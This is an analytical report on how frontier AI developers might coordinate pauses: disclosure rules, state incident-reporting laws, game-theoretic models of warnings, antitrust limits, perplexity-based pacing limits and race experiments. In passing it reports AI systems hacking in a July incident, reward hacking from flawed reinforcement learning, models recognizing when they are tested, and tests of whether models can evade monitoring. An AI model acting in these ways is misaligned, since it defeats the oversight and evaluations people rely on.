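Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a way to turn one developer's finding into a joint response. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
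4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who passes on the warning and who checks the response.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when work resumes |
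|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | the developer, by publishing its results | nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | each developer |
| Pausing agreement | the developer | the other developers, with contractual penalties | the developers together |
| Mutual auditor | a shared auditor | the auditor | the auditor |
| Legal requirement | a regulator | the regulator | the regulator |

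A developer that stays silent about a danger avoids having to pause before it knows whether anyone will follow. Pausing might cost it millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and bring bad publicity. In the two-developer example, suppose its private evidence puts the danger at 67%. If it says nothing and both race, it expects 2 points. If it pauses and the rival believes the warning and follows, it expects 5. If the rival dismisses the warning, it expects only a third of a point. Speaking up is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 36% chance that the rival will follow.

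Rivals also have good reasons to be suspicious. Alaga and Schuett note that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging one might do so to catch up. Repeated alarms that seem exaggerated could also make people ignore a justified one. They propose transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that several teams would have to cooperate to fake a test result.

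A shared auditor addresses more of the problem. It runs the same tests on everyone's models, so rivals can learn of a failure without having to trust a competitor. It also leaves the developer much less free to stay silent. Alaga and Schuett consider this version the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, though they eventually want a legal requirement. An intermediary could also ease the worry that direct talks between competitors would break antitrust law.

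Developers could train models to pass an auditor's tests, which is why Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test material secret. But rivals can't check a warning with a secret test, so they would have to trust the auditor. The tested model may also differ from the one the developer releases, as happened with GPT-4.

Alaga and Schuett had no empirical evidence that the scheme would work, but they had a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The first step is now common practice. In 2023, they thought that only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could serve as a shared auditor. METR's 2026 pilot gave it access to four developers' internal models, but did not commit any developer to pause if another's model failed. OpenAI's pause after the July incident resembles the second step without the third.

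### Telling the government first

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a 2024 design, borrows its method from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public. A dual-use capability is one that can help as well as harm, such as finding flaws in software. Anyone who finds such a capability in a model, including its developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher, reports it to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders," which include government agencies, other AI developers, and companies in exposed industries.

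Suppose a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into the computers that run power grids. The developer tells the coordinator, which informs the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the evaluation while the developer tightens security around the model. Together they use the model to find and repair weaknesses in the grid. If a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do little damage.

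In this design, the government checks the warning, so rivals would hear about it from a body with no stake in the race. That should make exaggeration less of a concern, provided the government has the staff and access to test the developer's claims. The developer can also limit what it reveals to competitors. But the design doesn't require anyone to pause. It gives defenders time to prepare, which makes sense when outsiders can fix the weakness a model would exploit. It helps less if the danger is that developers lose control of their own models, because the developers would then have to do most of the defending.

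A developer may still prefer to stay silent, because a report could leak trade secrets or damage its reputation. Testing can also create legal trouble, for example if a model works out classified information about nuclear weapons. A confidential channel reduces some of these risks, but rivals then learn of the warning only if the coordinator decides to tell them.

### What developers must now report

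California and New York have put a small part of this into law by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | since January 2026 | from January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
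| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly state report | 2027 | 2028 |

National Law Review sets out California's deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers New York's urgent cases and yearly reports. New York's new office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The public can report incidents in both states. In New York, a report must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

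Internal use matters because private signals tend to arise there. California's law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But these summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) shows.

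Rivals therefore learn very little from these reports. California's yearly publication will contain only anonymized, combined information, according to McGuireWoods (2025). A developer could read it and still not know which company had the incident or whether its own models had the same problem. New York's office can pass reports to other government bodies, which is closer to the coordinator's role, but that does not give rival developers access to them either.

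The laws may also miss important warnings. According to the same committee analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a rule would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI would no longer be disclosing alone.

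California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for staying silent, which is little compared with the revenue a pause might cost. Developers may also fail to keep public promises to disclose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control.

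*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more open system, modeled on the rules that make banks disclose their risks. Developers would have to publish their safety-evaluation results, incident counts and use of computing power, so that competitors and the public could scrutinize them. Current law has only partial equivalents, according to the paper. Evaluation results and incident counts would help rivals judge a warning, but figures on computing power would mostly show them who is ahead, which can make a close and decisive race more dangerous.

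## What public statements can and cannot do

Suppose a developer finds a danger and writes privately to each of its four rivals. Every rival now has the evidence, but none knows whether the other three have it too. If the developer holds a press conference instead, each rival learns of the danger and also learns that the others have heard about it. An announcement can therefore change what rivals do even when they all already knew its content, as in the example of the student who says aloud that the instructor will be late.

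### Messages and acknowledgements

Private messages may not work as well as public statements, even if everyone confirms receiving them. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a puzzle called the electronic mail game. Two AI developers can stand in for its players, though the game is not about AI.

An alarming result is either a fluke or a sign of real danger, and only developer A knows which. If it is a fluke, the payoffs are those in the first column of the earlier table, and racing is best whatever the rival does. If the danger is real, the payoffs lie halfway between the two columns, so a developer should slow only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. When the danger is real, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, and the exchange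 ends when one is lost. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to race or slow.

Suppose B has received no message. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the state in which no message is sent has a probability of 51%. B therefore races, because a fluke (51%) is much more likely than a real danger with a lost message (about 2.5%, or 5% of 49%).

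Suppose A knows that the danger is real and has sent one message but had no reply. Either the message got lost or B's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because B replies only if the message arrives, so A puts the chance that B received it at 48.7%. B races if it did not receive the message, so A cannot be 80% sure that B will slow, and A races too. If B has sent one reply and heard nothing back, it faces the same odds about whether A received the reply, and the argument repeats for any number of messages. The computers send 20 messages on average when the danger is real, and both developers still race. More reliable messages do not help, because they only raise the 48.7% toward 50%, which is still below 80%.

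The result depends on how much confidence a developer needs. If the danger were great enough for the second column to apply, 48.7% would exceed the required one in three, and private messages could be enough. The proof also assumes that both sides follow every step of the argument, but real executives would probably consider the matter settled after two or three replies.

According to *Faulty Communication*, the problem persists when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. The leaders of AI companies often meet in such partial groups, as Hassabis and Amodei did at Davos. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), the remedy is a mediator who informs both players directly. Suppose an auditor sends each developer the same warning, again with a 5% chance of losing each message. A developer that receives it is 95% sure that its rival did too,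 which is more than the 80% it needs. This is another argument for the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme.

### Why a public signal gets extra weight

A drawback of announcements is that people may rely on them more than their accuracy justifies. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) explains why, using a model of many small parties that applies to developers only by analogy. Each party follows Woodford's rule for balancing the true state θ against what others do, where r is the weight on matching others (Woodford's 1 − ξ).

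Each party sees a public signal y, which everyone sees, and a private signal x_i of its own. Let α be the precision of the public signal, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error, and let β be the precision of each private signal. In equilibrium, each party chooses

a_i = [αy + (1 − r)βx_i] / [α + (1 − r)β]

Someone who cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by α and β. Someone who also wants to match others gives the private signal less weight, multiplying that weight by 1 − r.

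Suppose a public report suggests that the danger justifies a restraint of 2, while a developer's own tests suggest 10. If the two are equally precise, the developer's best estimate is 6. Its rivals have also seen the report, so it expects their private results to average 6 and their estimates to average 4. It expects them to put that average at 3. With r = 0.85, which matches Woodford's value for the United States, the developer chooses a restraint of about 3, half of what it believes the danger justifies. If the two figures were swapped, it would choose about 9, because the public report gets 87% of the weight in both cases. A reassuring public statement can therefore stop developers from acting on their own alarming results, and an alarming one can prompt restraint from developers whose own tests found little.

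*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds, in a broader class of models, that people respond more to public information and their combined behavior is more volatile when actions are strategic complements, meaning each party wants to do more as others do more. The opposite happens when each party wants to do less as others do more, and Morris and Shin show that people then give their private evidence extra weight. If one developer's restraint mainly encouraged its rivals to speed up, public warnings would have less influence than their accuracy deserved.

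### When a noisy statement does harm

Errors in private signals differ from party to party, while an error in a public signal pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin judge outcomes only by how close actions come to θ, because in their model one party's gain from matching others is another's loss. By this standard, greater precision in the public signal does harm when

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β

In this range, a small improvement in the public signal makes people rely on it more than the improvement justifies. Under their welfare formula, a public signal is worse than none when α is below (2r − 1)β.

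| Weight on matching others (r) | A little more precision does harm if α/β is below | The signal is worse than silence if α/β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | never | never |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.105 | 0.70 |

Svensson (2005) argued in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model supports openness. The threshold in the middle column never exceeds one eighth, so more precision does harm only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each party's private information. Svensson also pointed out that a public signal as precise as the private ones always leaves people better off than no public signal.

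That benchmark is reasonable for a central bank, whose economists probably know at least as much about the economy as a typical company does. It is less safe for AI, because a developer could learn far more from unpublished tests of its own model than from a rival's remark in an interview. At r = 0.85, the remark is worse than silence if it is less than 70% as precise as the tests. But Morris and Shin give no value to acting together, whereas in the two-developer example each developer gets 5 points from a joint slowdown and only 1 from a joint race. A warning that overstated the danger might still be worth having if it got developers to slow down together.

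For an outsider who cares only about the industry's average pace, errors in public evidence matter more than errors in private evidence, which partly cancel out across developers. With five developers and equally precise signals, such an outsider would want developers to put 83% of the weight on private evidence, but developers with r = 0.85 would put 13% on it. These developers would also have less reason to pay for their own tests, since they would hardly use the results.

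Publishing economic statistics involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures seemed to make financial markets too volatile. A developer deciding whether to publish a first account of an incident within days faces the same choice, because its rivals may give early mistakes so much weight that later corrections cannot easily undo their effect.

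### Evidence, preferences and commitments

Developers make public statements about the danger, what they want to happen, and what they will do. A rival needs different reasons to believe each kind of statement.

A developer's evidence is easiest to believe when someone outside the company has checked it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders with access to internal data assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on hidden material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions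 make METR's work harder to check, but thought the details could give competitors a "roadmap." Rivals therefore have a conclusion from a source that does not compete with them, but they cannot reproduce the reasoning behind it.

A statement of preference is harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Such a statement is easy to make, so whether a rival should believe it depends on the speaker's incentives. If the first column of payoffs applies, a developer that persuades its rival to slow does best by continuing to race (6 points against 5), so the rival should ignore the statement. In the second column, a developer whose rival believes it and slows does better by slowing too (5 against 3). The rival still has some reason for doubt, because a developer that has already decided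 to race also gains when its rival slows (3 against 1) and would therefore make the same statement.

A conditional statement also doesn't settle who slows down first, so developers could all make one and keep racing while waiting for the others. But it can show that the speaker is worried. In the earlier example, each developer kept racing because it saw only a 25% chance that the other was worried, and believable public statements from both would remove that obstacle. The July staff statement also expressed a preference, without committing any company to slow down. According to Fortune, its signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so rivals could see that leaders at several companies were concerned.

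A company's commitment is believable if others would notice a breach and the company would suffer for it. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not rivals did the same, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Being watched in this way would make the two companies' later promises about their pace easier to trust. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that the arrangement would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they made its terms definite and public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

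Anthropic's share prospectus shows how legal liability affects wording. It states, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." It also disclosed that the company had postponed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scathing about the company, but because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, it accepts that some postponement took place. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date.

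### Other reasons to call for restraint

Critics suspect that calls for restraint serve the companies that make them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, said investors were being asked to pay for the company's "safety credibility" and that the essay reinforced it. TheWrap adds that a slower pace would lower investors' expectations and that frontier models are expensive to keep improving. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, and dismisses the company's conditional June pledge as one it would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

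The main reply is that restraint also costs these companies money. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the likely market reaction is a strong incentive against slowing down, and AI shares did fall in the week after the essay. Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering, citing safety. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short run, but says that at other times it does not. The market evidence is also mixed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning its training delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

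A developer can have commercial motives and still be sincere. The value of its statement to a rival depends on how likely an insincere developer would have been to make the same one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer would really slow. If 90% of sincere developers and 60% of insincere ones would make a certain statement, hearing it raises the estimate only to 50%. If the statement comes with a sacrifice that 90% of sincere developers but only 10% of insincere ones would accept, the estimate rises to 86%. With payoffs halfway between the two columns, only the statement with the sacrifice would persuade the rival to slow.

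### Antitrust law

Even sincere developers may hesitate to agree on a slowdown, because competitors who agree to produce less can break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever their justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement of this kind.

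Felstead applies the law to the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and finds that the legal risk depends on how the pause works. A developer that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it makes no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists.

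Safety might not be an accepted defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by individual states.

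Legal risk discourages a slowdown most when the danger is moderate. Suppose it lowers the value of a joint slowdown from 5 points to 4.6. In the second column of the table, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will also slow down rises only from 33% to 38%. Halfway between the columns, it rises from 80% to 95%. If legal risk lowers the value by half a point or more there, even certainty is not enough.

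Amodei wanted the US government to give leading developers antitrust waivers so that they could coordinate. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both can be right, because they may be talking about different measures. A developer can admit evaluators, monitor its agents and delay its own models without anyone's agreement, but it needs other developers to agree to a joint limit on the pace of progress. TheWrap cites a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a shared body to coordinate safety testing, which Altman thought they would have to create without government support.

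On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The leaders of the other three companies had endorsed the essay within a day, which the plaintiffs could cite as evidence of an agreement, although executives can also endorse the same idea independently. Developers can have more confidence in one another when their statements respond to each other clearly, but such statements also look more like an agreement.

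In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, which contains antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, which could become cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and these could clarify when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. But such guidance does not bind state prosecutors and would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing. A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

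### Perplexity as a common measure

A joint limit also requires a measure that shows when a developer has reached it. In late November 2026, Pachocki proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

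OpenAI measured its models on its internal code. The middle column below converts each figure into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
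| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | further abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity has remained informative for years, whereas ordinary benchmarks become useless once models solve them. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not suggest a first limit or a date.

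On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for success. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on a capabilities index.

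| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's curve also shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Developers relying on the curve would have seen almost no progress while models were improving rapidly. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect advances made after pretraining, and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements."

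Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, because people tend to do so once a measure becomes a target. For instance, a developer near the limit could leave some material out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. A limit on pretraining would also encourage more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores if the rewards are flawed. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining scored somewhat lower on misaligned behavior, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

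Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how the company divides its computing power. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that developers spend on improving capabilities, and counting doubtful cases toward the limit so that companies gain little by relabeling their work. A combination of measures is harder to manipulate than a single number, but it gives developers more to disagree about when deciding whether a rival has crossed the threshold.

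Developers can compare even a single score across models only if they test the models under the same conditions. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 bytes of text, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is divided among fewer predictions. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's only because both models split text in the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data.

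MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures help developers monitor a limit, but OpenAI acknowledged that its own figures also gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Emery-Xu and colleagues found this kind of knowledge risky in a close and decisive race.

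## How much of the delay comes from incentives

Better information cannot shorten a delay if developers already know enough about the danger and about each other but still gain by continuing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers race for this reason even when they can see each other perfectly, until the gain from further progress falls to the hazard rate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much such incentives speed developers up and which incentive matters most. The results apply to AI developers directly rather than by analogy, but the model's inputs are judgments about a scenario, not estimates.

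### A prize and a shared hazard

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. More capability research ends the period sooner but makes it more dangerous, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a faster developer has less of it at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three.

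Speed pays in two ways. Profits arrive sooner, and a developer that finishes before its rivals is more likely to win a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's final value. Developer i's payoff is

U_i = exp(−H) · exp(−rT_i) · (B + Πp_i)

Here H is the hazard added up over the whole period and averaged over the three developers, so exp(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. T_i is the number of months developer i takes, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, B is what the developer keeps whoever wins, Π is the prize and p_i is its chance of winning it. That chance depends on who finishes first and by how much:

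p_i = exp(−κT_i) / Σ_j exp(−κT_j)

Gan sets κ at 0.075. At that value, a developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

Let V be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise if all three developers took one month longer. V is about 8.3% when they race and shrinks as they slow down. If one developer takes the extra month alone, it loses 0.25% of its expected value because its profits come later. It loses another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Since it is one of three equal sources of danger, its delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by V/3. The extra month is worth taking if V/3 is at least 2.75%, that is, if V is at least 8.25%.

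If a common rule delayed all three developers, nobody's chance at the prize would change and the danger would fall by the full amount. A month's delay would then be worthwhile whenever V was at least 0.25%. Part of the difference comes from competition for the prize. The rest is an externality, because a developer that slows down ignores the two thirds of the added safety that benefits its rivals.

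The table shows where developers end up with each combination of these forces.

| Forces at work | Developers stop slowing when V falls to | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
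| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the risk due to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. If the externality goes first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much benefit to offset any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

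These percentages are shares of the extra risk from racing, so they do not measure how much of a delay after a warning comes from incentives.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the three companies, the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a safety regime that would cut that chance to 40%. Gan assumes the other inputs, such as the size of the prize.

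Gan also infers the strength of the contest, κ, from the assumption that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, choosing the value that makes this their best option. Discounting and the externality would justify racing only where V is below 0.75%, so the contest has to account for racing at higher values. But everyone in the model knows the danger and expects rivals to do exactly what they do. If real developers race partly because they doubt each other, this method would attribute the effect of that doubt to the contest.

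The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%. Below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because delay improves safety so little that discounting and the externality push developers past the assumed pace even without the contest.

Many people in the field estimate a risk close to that limit. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophe. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Gan replies that such figures also cover futures in which AI advances slowly, so the chance at full speed should be higher. But developers act on their own beliefs, and in this model a developer that puts the chance at 10%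 would race even if there were no prize for finishing first.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Rushing then shortens the time spent living with dangerous systems so much that a 50% research share is not the best choice at any strength of contest. If κ stays at 0.075, developers in a 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most they can because Gan holds safety research at 5%.

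The common rule's 69-month figure also deserves some skepticism. Developers' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so by the end it is about 2,900 times larger and they can devote only 0.06% of it to capability research. Investors seem unlikely to pay for such growth while capabilities barely improve. A more modest rule that delayed the end by at most a year would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

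### What a warning would change

The condition for racing shows how a warning would affect developers, although Gan does not model one. Suppose all three developers learn that every source of danger is 1.8 times as large as they thought. This raises the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 92% and makes each month of delay worth 1.8 times as much. If the contest and the externality stay the same, the developers would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the takeoff period would last about 29 months instead of 18.

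In this calibration, incentives make developers go too fast, but developers still respond to news. If they kept the same pace after an alarming warning, that would suggest that they did not believe it, that it also raised the prize, or that something outside the model kept them from slowing down.

However, if the contest is twice as decisive, developers hit the 95% limit on capability research and would go faster if they could. By Gan's condition, a warning that raised the danger by 45% would then not change their pace. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example, news of a higher hazard brought the stopping date forward but left developers racing for another year and a half. Incentives can therefore cause a real delay when the gain from racing is well above the level at which developers would start to slow.

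Requiring more safety work would help less than limiting speed. If each of the three developers had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, they would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects little change of pace from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Publishing every capability finding at once would remove both the contest and the externality, since nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would advance everyone's technology. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

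### More competitors, and one that holds back

More competitors make the race faster in Gan's model. A race between two developers would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while a race between four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Each additional developer is one more rival the others can take the prize from, and each developer then bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

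Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model each new developer brings its own computing power. Each company splits its share between speed and safety. With more companies, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and disaster is more likely when it does.

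They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them race, even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a similar race between countries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating investment despite acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. If developers are in this position, their warnings are consistent with their racing, and further proof of danger might not stop them.

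Below the critical number, however, more money can reduce the risk, because companies spend part of it on safety.

The two models differ somewhat on what happens when one developer slows alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if the developer's promise to slow is credible. Gan finds that rivals' reaction to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With N developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is 3 times that amount for three developers and 15 times for five. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

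A large sacrifice by one developer has only a small effect on the others. If one of Gan's three developers cuts capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as if the same limit bound all three. The developer that makes the sacrifice also gives up almost all its chance of winning the prize.

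### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people race even when they have good information. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played rival companies online. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

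Only players who won or tied risked losing everything for their unsafe choices. The probability was the share of rounds they had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 for two who always played safe. But a player facing a safe opponent in a nine-round race could win the prize with a single unsafe move and a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 points.

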